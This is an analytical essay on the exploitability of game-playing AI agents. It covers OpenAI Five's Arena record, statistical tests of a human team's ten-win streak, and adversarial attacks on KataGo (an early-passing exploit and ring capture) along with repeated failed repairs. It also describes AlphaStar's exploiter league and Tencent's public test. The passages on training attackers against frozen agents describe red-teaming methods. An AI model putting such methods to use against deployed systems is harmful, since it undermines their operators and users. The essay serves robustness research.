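*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines an agent's exploitability as the difference between what a perfect player is guaranteed to get and what the agent gets against the opponent that beats it most often. Two perfect Dota teams would each win half their games, averaged over both sides of the map, so OpenAI Five's exploitability is its loss rate against such an opponent minus 0.5. Even an agent with zero exploitability would lose half its games to a perfect opponent.

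By this definition, OpenAI Five was almost as exploitable as an agent can be. Berner and colleagues report that Rerun, the agent OpenAI trained after the Arena, won over 98 percent of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, so OpenAI Five's worst-case loss rate is at least 98 percent.

Rerun may simply have been better at Dota, which would make this result less alarming than it sounds. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how hard it is to learn to beat an agent. By that measure, the ten-win team is more worrying than Rerun, because it found its method within four days, while training Rerun took about a fifth of the enormous amount of computing used to train OpenAI Five.

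### How precise the figures are

OpenAI Five lost 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58 percent. If the games were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about 0.43 to 0.78 percent. Leaving out the abandoned games raises the loss rate to 1.02 percent, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.38 percent.

But the games were not independent, because many teams played more than once. Ten losses to one team are weaker evidence about the general loss rate than ten losses to ten different teams. A rough correction is to treat teams, rather than games, as independent and assume that the other 32 human wins were spread as evenly as possible over the other 28 winning teams. This widens the interval for the loss rate across all games to about 0.26 to 0.90 percent.

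Even the wider interval is fairly narrow, but it applies only to similar players with similar practice. Another week of the Arena with the same kind of players would have given OpenAI a more precise average win rate, but perhaps no better idea of the worst case.

The record against professional teams gives a much less precise estimate of how often OpenAI Five would lose. Berner and colleagues list twelve straight wins between October 2018 and April 2019. If OpenAI Five lost each game with probability q, it would win all twelve with probability (1 − q)^12, which is 5 percent when q is 22 percent. Their list is therefore compatible with a loss rate of up to about 22 percent. Irpan, writing just after the OG match, counted only four 2-0 series, or eight wins, which would raise the limit to about 31 percent. OpenAI Five would have needed about 300 straight wins to lower the limit to 1 percent.

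Arena teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, which left little time to learn. Even a team with a 30 percent chance of winning each game would lose its first two about half the time. It might then give up without knowing that it had a fair chance of winning a later game.

OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, predicted that his team would win very reliably after 50 games, but nobody tested this. At 45 minutes each, 50 games would take 37.5 hours, and the most anyone played in the Arena was nearly 30 hours.

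Some evidence from another game suggests that this sort of practice matters. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested a program that plays competitive Pokémon against three people. The program won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against a player who had qualified for the world championships. The feedback was that it was very strong at first, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

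### Was the ten-win team just lucky?

Suppose every team had the same 0.58 percent chance of winning each game. The chance of winning ten particular games in a row would be 0.0058^10, or about 4 in 10^23. The streak could have started at any of the 7,257 games, so a fairer estimate multiplies this by 7,257, which still gives only about 3 in 10^19.

The argument holds even if the ten wins did not come in a row. Player.One and ONE Esports describe a streak, while Engadget says only that one team won ten games. Playing 100 games would have taken nearly all of the Arena's 78 hours. Even over that many games, a team with the average 0.6 percent chance of winning each one would have had less than a one in a billion chance of winning ten or more. The teams clearly did not all have the same chance of winning.

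If the ten wins were consecutive, they also give a rough minimum for how good the team was. Suppose its chance of winning each game was p. Allowing for every possible starting point, the probability of seeing a ten-game streak somewhere in the Arena was at most

7,257 × p^10

The probability of the streak is 5 percent when p, the team's chance of winning each game, is about 0.30. A lower p would make the streak even less likely, so p was probably above 0.3, more than 50 times the average.

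This calculation is deliberately cautious because it treats every Arena game as a chance for an equally good team to start a streak, although most teams were much worse and played only two or three games. It also allows p to change. If the team improved during the streak, 0.3 is a minimum for the geometric mean of its ten win probabilities (the tenth root of their product). The calculation depends on the reports of a streak being correct.

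The team may well have been able to win most of its games against OpenAI Five. The same reasoning would put its chance of winning a game at 0.74 or higher only if someone had chosen the team in advance and watched just those ten games. The minimum should be lower because the team came to attention only through its streak.

With an even chance in every game, a team that played 40 games, about as many as fit into 30 hours, would have less than a 2 percent chance of winning ten in a row at some point. This team's chances therefore seem to have been better than even, at least after it found its method. But no source reports how many games it lost, and the evidence is weaker if several equally good teams had less luck.

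The other human wins look much more like luck. Most teams played so few games that, if every team had the same chance of winning, nearly all of the 42 wins would have gone to different teams. Berner and colleagues count 32 wins outside the streak, spread across 28 teams, which is fairly close to that pattern.

### Why the 24 percent win rate is misleading

GamesBeat compares OpenAI Five's 99.4 percent win rate with the 24 percent win rate of human teams that won at least once. The 24 percent overstates a good team's chance of beating the system because it leaves out every team that never won.

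Suppose that thousands of teams play six games each, and that every team has the same 0.58 percent chance of winning a game. Nearly all of them lose all six. If we count only the teams that won at least once, almost all of them won exactly one game, so their combined win rate is about 17 percent, even though they are no better than the other teams.

If there were 29 real winning teams, they also averaged about six games each. Their win rate without the ten-game streak was about 19 percent, hardly more than the 17 percent that selection alone would produce. If there were only 22 winning teams, they averaged more games each, and selection alone would produce a win rate of about 13 percent.

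A fairer measure would count only the games each team played after its first win. A team that had won by luck would go back to losing almost every game. The Arena's leaderboard recorded the results needed to calculate this, but no report gives the figure.

### Did losses rise as players shared what they learned?

Players discussed the system's weaknesses throughout the Arena, so later teams should have had an advantage. Three totals make it possible to look for a trend: WIN.gg's count of wins in the first 1,000 games, the count after 1,932 games in Vice's *We Will Win*, and OpenAI's final result.

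| Games | Human wins | Wins per 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1,001 to 1,932 | 6 | 6.4 |
| 1,933 to 7,257 | 33 | 6.2 |

The human teams' win rate seems to double after the first 1,000 games, but the low early rate is based on only three wins. If the rate had been constant throughout, the teams would have had about a 17 percent chance of winning three or fewer of those games. Their first win came in game 459, which is a slightly stronger sign of a change, because at a constant rate they had about a 7 percent chance of waiting at least that long.

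The human win rate after the 1,932nd game was 1.33 times the rate before it. The 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from 0.64 to 2.8, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about a third to a near tripling.

The middle count also has two problems. Vice reports that one of the nine wins was under investigation because the leaderboard showed a single player winning in seven minutes. OpenAI probably removed that win later, since the shortest human win in Player.One's final figures took more than 26 minutes. Vice also counted 1,602 games still in progress. Human wins took longer than games that people abandoned early, so they appeared in the totals later.

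Vice reports that players learned from a game by Niklas "Wagamama" Högström that OpenAI Five never tried to deny its towers, that is, to destroy its own nearly lost towers so that the enemy would earn less gold. They also concluded that it was bad at split-pushing, which could mean either using the tactic or defending against it.

Apart from the team that won ten games, humans did no better in the remaining 5,000-plus games than they had before. Hearing about the weakness evidently did not help most teams much, but the mix of players may also have changed. If more casual players joined at the weekend, the average human win rate could have stayed flat even while experienced teams improved. Separating these effects would require each team's results by date.

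### Brockman's argument for more confidence

In GamesBeat, Greg Brockman said the Arena gave OpenAI more confidence that future AI systems in the real world could be made "robust and hard to subvert". He said that anyone on the internet had been free to try to break OpenAI Five, and that the Dota community had worked together, "cataloging every weakness", but that nobody had found the sort of easy exploit that works on hand-written game bots.

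There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI Five had no easy exploits. In 2017, the public needed only about 1,000 games to find three ways of beating OpenAI's one-on-one bot, most of which looked easy. Nobody is known to have found an easy way to beat OpenAI Five in more than seven times as many games.

If none of the 3,193 teams found one, another such team would probably have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding one in its few games. This estimate assumes that the teams searched independently, which isn't entirely true because they shared advice.

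gwern had proposed a similar test before the Arena. If players around the world coordinated and still couldn't drag OpenAI Five into long games or find a trick, gwern wrote, it would be safe to conclude that it was very good. OpenAI Five came close to passing, but at least one team did find a method that worked repeatedly.

Brockman's argument covers only easy exploits, so that team's wins don't contradict it. That limit is reasonable if the concern is that ordinary users will stumble on a failure. The argument is much less reassuring about people who want to subvert a system, because some of them will be skilled and patient.

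Berner and colleagues asked whether creative or unfamiliar play could "consistently" exploit OpenAI Five. They answered with the overall win rate, the number of winning teams and the number of losses, and did not mention that one team had won ten times. Those totals cannot show whether a particular team could win consistently.

The players also had much less time and access than a determined attacker might. They had 78 hours and could not download the network, run thousands of practice games against it or train a program to beat it. Researchers with that kind of access to strong Go programs later found ways to beat them.

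OpenAI also didn't choose the players or pay them to look for weaknesses. In gwern's discussion, a commenter named atlatic doubted that professional teams would practice the 17-hero version of Dota without a large prize, perhaps $1 million, when ordinary tournaments already paid them to practice the full game. Irpan had expected every professional team to try anyway, but a team could try a few games for publicity without practicing for weeks.

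*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a test better suited to finding exploits. The researchers invited the top two finishers from the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses in three programs that play the board game Diplomacy. The pair played 35 games against each program. OpenAI could have run a test like this as well as the Arena. It would have covered far fewer styles of play, but it would have given good players time to learn.

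The Arena's restrictions are another reason for caution, since players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. In the developers' question-and-answer session, archived by gwern, a user called Decency calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 five-hero teams, compared with 167,549,733 for all 117. The Arena allowed about 0.004 percent of possible teams.

The missing heroes may have mattered most for split-pushing, the tactic that worked. According to aquamarlin391, another commenter in gwern's discussion, the pool left out the heroes who make split-pushing possible. The ten-win team evidently managed without them, but if the commenter is right that those heroes are much better at it, the tactic might have been even more effective in the full game.

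Brockman also responded to people who thought the losses showed that the system couldn't adapt. In a remark reproduced by Packt Hub, he said that critics had blamed the 2018 defeats on an inability to do strategy, and added, "So we trained for longer." He said they were now blaming an inability to adapt, when the system was losing 0.7 percent of its games to the entire internet.

He was right that more training had fixed much of what went wrong in 2018, but the criticism still applies because the frozen model could not learn a defense once a team had found a method that worked. Packt Hub missed this because it wrongly thought the system was still learning during the Arena.

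The last step in Brockman's argument, from one game to future AI systems, is the weakest. He claimed only that the result raised OpenAI's confidence, and it probably should have, since both Irpan and OpenAI had thought clever tricks might work. But Berner and colleagues expected their methods to carry over only to two-sided contests that a computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of times at once, and most of the real-world uses Brockman had in mind are very different from such contests.

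## Trained opponents and public tests of other game agents

A program can train against one frozen opponent for far longer than the 78 hours human teams had in the Arena, and it can try moves that no person would consider. Researchers have built such programs for Go and a few other games. Nobody is known to have built one to attack OpenAI Five, but OpenAI's Rerun beat OpenAI Five in over 98 percent of games.

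### Rerun

Berner and colleagues had spent ten months modifying a single network as the game and their own code changed. In May 2019 they began training Rerun to compare this approach with starting over using the final rules and network design. Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing and was still improving when they stopped training it.

Rerun was probably just better at Dota, since it learned by playing against itself and nothing in its training rewarded tricks that work only on OpenAI Five. OpenAI rated its agents on a scale called TrueSkill, on which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80 percent of games. A lead of about 20 points would win 98 percent, and OpenAI Five had passed 200 points early in its training. Berner and colleagues concluded that the repeatedly modified network had leveled off below the skill a fresh one could reach.

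Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain why a result like this doesn't count as an exploit. They would hesitate to call a stronger agent an attack, even one trained with a fraction of the original's computing. They look instead for a circle in which the attacker beats its target, the target beats a third player, and that player beats the attacker. Rerun's 98 percent win rate against OpenAI Five would point to a specific weakness if Rerun had lost to ordinary human teams that OpenAI Five could beat, but Berner and colleagues report no games between Rerun and people.

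The team that won ten games in the Arena may fit this pattern better than Rerun does. The team beat OpenAI Five, OpenAI Five beat OG, and OG would presumably have beaten the team. But nobody tested that last matchup, and the team's players might have been better than their obscurity suggests.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program publicly available at the time. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

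The attacking program started from random parameters and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the researchers wanted it to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to the parameters. At first it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so it trained against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

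The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented these passes, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

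They repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious weakness. The second attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 percent of 50 games at ten million visits, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on expensive home hardware. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

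Training this second attacker took 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. Amateurs could still beat it, even though KataGo beats professionals. Its wins therefore came from a specific weakness in KataGo, whereas Rerun's wins did not show that OpenAI Five had such a weakness.

A person could also use the method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

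KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. A few people had noticed that Go programs misjudged ring-shaped groups, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used this to win. Most KataGo users weren't looking for weaknesses, whereas many Arena players were looking for them in OpenAI Five. Even so, three years of public use had not revealed a method that beats KataGo almost every time, so the Arena's 78 hours seem short for finding a similar weakness in OpenAI Five.

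Wang and colleagues think that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, so the agent learns to resist them during training and only the harder ones remain. This would explain why nobody found an easy way to beat OpenAI Five, and it is also a reason not to conclude that no harder way exists.

A trained attacker has also beaten a copy of AlphaZero, an earlier self-play program. Wang and colleagues recount that the attacker, trained by Timbers and colleagues, won 65 percent of games when the copy used 800 visits. The copy probably played at least as well as a top-200 professional.

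### Attempts to repair KataGo

OpenAI could probably have trained OpenAI Five to resist the ten-win team's strategy. But what happened to KataGo suggests that other teams might then have beaten OpenAI Five with a slightly different strategy.

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Later versions learned to beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained that attacker further against a defended version, and the attacker's win rate rose from zero back up to 92 percent. The extra training used 8 percent as much computing as the defense. Another attacker won 56 percent of its games against a version from May 2024, even when that version used 65,536 visits.

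They also found a trick that did not involve rings. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, which let the attacker revive a group that had been effectively captured. The trick won 91 percent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

Next, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new attacker. The final version beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. But the last attacker, which trained against that final version, won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker that had never faced the intermediate versions won 81 percent at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing. It won only 4 percent at 4,096 visits, so the defense helped somewhat.

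In this experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Protecting an agent from one known method takes little computing, but the protection doesn't carry over well to variations that a human would handle just as easily.

For their last defense, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different kind of neural network, a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network built up its evaluation of the board from small neighborhoods, and Wu had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. The new program still lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits.

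With the network design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. An opponent that always has the same blind spots as the agent may never exploit them. OpenAI Five also trained against its past versions, but these could easily have shared its blind spots.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since moved to transformer networks that play much better. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives little reason to expect the new design alone to fix the problem. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that Go programs still have trouble with circular groups, among other things.

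### Attacks in other games

Later attempts to train attackers have had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. For each frozen agent, the researchers trained an attacker to beat it, stopping when the attacker no longer improved. The attackers eventually won more than half of their games against agents from every training method tested. Against agents from one method, they won 96 percent on one side of the screen and 91 percent on the other. But a win rate above half could just mean that the attacker was the better fighter, as Rerun was probably the better Dota player.

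In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), attackers gained much less against Solly, an agent that plays liar's poker, a game of bidding and bluffing. An attacker won about 1 unit per round against a version of Solly from early in its training, but only about 0.25 against later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would have earned 2 units per round. Self-play had evidently made Solly harder to exploit, so agents trained this way don't always end up as exploitable as KataGo.

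Even the Solly result shows only the minimum an attacker could win, because a better attacker might have won more. For small enough games, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the best possible opponent exactly, as *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does, but Dota 2 is far too large for that. A failed attack on OpenAI Five would have been encouraging, but it could not have proved that OpenAI Five had no weaknesses.

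### AlphaStar and its league

Two other companies tested video-game agents against the public around the same time as OpenAI. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and commands an army. Tencent's agent plays Honor of Kings, a game for two teams of five that closely resembles Dota 2.

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar | Tencent's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the test | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 |
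| Games | 7,257 | 90 | 642,047 |
| Win rate | 99.4% | About 68% | 97.7% |
| Opponents | Anyone | Ranked players of similar strength | Top-ranked players |
| Opponents knew they were playing an AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opponents could return to try again | Yes | Only by chance | Yes |

AlphaStar has by far the lowest win rate, but *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that it was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. The game's matchmaking system looks for opponents of similar strength, so even an excellent player loses often. According to a forum member in *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), the final version won 25 of 30 games with one of the game's three factions and 18 of 30 with each of the other two. OpenAI Five's win rate of 99.4 percent is due in good part to the many Arena teams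 that had no real chance against it.

AlphaStar used anonymous accounts and played only people who had agreed to take part, but they did not know which of their games were against it. According to Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, these games affected players' ratings as usual, so they had the normal reasons to try to win. But they couldn't study AlphaStar or plan a second attempt. Scientific American reported that players noticed its accounts after 50 games in an earlier round of the test, and DeepMind cut that round short. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions did not directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The Arena, despite its limits, came closer to measuring that.

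DeepMind instead looked for exploits during training. It argued that "playing to win is insufficient" (DeepMind, 2019) and built a league of agents with different roles. Three main agents, one for each faction, trained to beat every opponent. Three "main exploiters" trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared. When a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reached a time limit, DeepMind added a frozen copy of it to the league for the main agents to practice against. DeepMind then reset the exploiter to its starting point, a network trained to imitate human games, and trained it again.

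A main agent played its current self in about a third of its games. It played most of its other opponents more often if they beat it more often, so if it forgot how to handle an old strategy, it would soon face that strategy again. OpenAI Five's training had no such correction, because a past version's score didn't rise when that version won.

One of Vinyals and colleagues' smaller experiments shows how a rating can hide this kind of forgetting. They compared an agent trained only by self-play with one that also practiced against the past versions it found hardest. The agents had nearly the same rating, 1,519 and 1,540, but the self-play agent's worst win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the other agent. OpenAI Five's training fell between the two methods, and OpenAI published no comparable worst-case figure.

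Vinyals and colleagues also counted about three million rock-paper-scissors trios in the league, in which each agent beat the next at least 70 percent of the time and at least one agent was an exploiter. Only about 200 trios consisted entirely of main agents. Agents trained to play the game well can therefore look easy to rank, even when an exploiter could upset the ranking. OpenAI rated OpenAI Five mostly against its own earlier versions, which were not exploiters.

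The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became harder to exploit. This is better evidence of robustness than OpenAI had for OpenAI Five, although it covers only attacks that DeepMind's exploiters could learn in the time they had.

### Tencent's public test

The largest of these tests ran from May 1 to 5, 2020. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Tencent admitted only top-ranked players, let them play as often as they liked, and offered a title and in-game rewards for winning. Teams could choose from 40 heroes and use any item. In the ten weeks before the test, the agent won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams, which Tencent encouraged to try different strategies.

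The agent lost 14,767 of its public matches, or 2.3 percent. That is about four times OpenAI Five's loss rate in the Arena, but Tencent's agent faced stronger players and played with fewer restrictions, so it wasn't necessarily weaker.

Tencent's test was a clear improvement on the Arena in its choice of opponents and the freedom it gave them. It also measured the average win rate precisely, with a confidence interval of 97.66 to 97.74 percent. But the extra games make an exploit even harder to detect from the average. Sixty teams could each have won ten games in a row, as one team did in the Arena, and lowered the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Tencent published only the totals, so readers can't tell whether any team had such a streak.

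Tencent had also tested a one-on-one agent at the ChinaJoy games fair in 2019, offering a $600 phone to anyone who beat it. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it lost 4 of 2,100 matches. Players had beaten OpenAI's one-on-one bot with three methods after roughly half as many matches. So public testing doesn't always turn up an easy exploit, even with a prize, though visitors to a fair may have had little time to look for one.

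### An attack that nobody has tried

KataGo could beat the best human players but lost nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs could beat. OpenAI Five might have had an equally severe weakness, since it too learned mainly by self-play and never changed during the test. But the comparison may not hold, because Dota 2 is a very different game from Go and OpenAI deliberately varied the heroes, items and starting conditions in training. The ten-win team also seems to have used a tactic that works against human teams, whereas the strategy that beat KataGo fails against people.

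No known published study describes an opponent trained specifically to beat OpenAI Five, so the size of OpenAI Five's worst weakness is unmeasured. Researchers could have measured part of it by training a new AI team against the frozen network and then having that team play ordinary human teams. If the new team regularly beat OpenAI Five but lost to average players, general skill could not explain its wins.

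Training an attacker against OpenAI Five would have taken a lot of computing, but not more than OpenAI could manage. The ring attack took 14 percent as much computing as KataGo's training. The same share of OpenAI Five's training would have been roughly 70 percent of the computing OpenAI used for Rerun. An attack that needed as small a share as the passing trick would have taken less than 1 percent of Rerun's computing. These comparisons are very rough, because a Dota attacker would have to control five heroes through a 45-minute game with most of the map hidden. Outside researchers would also have needed OpenAI to give them access to the network.
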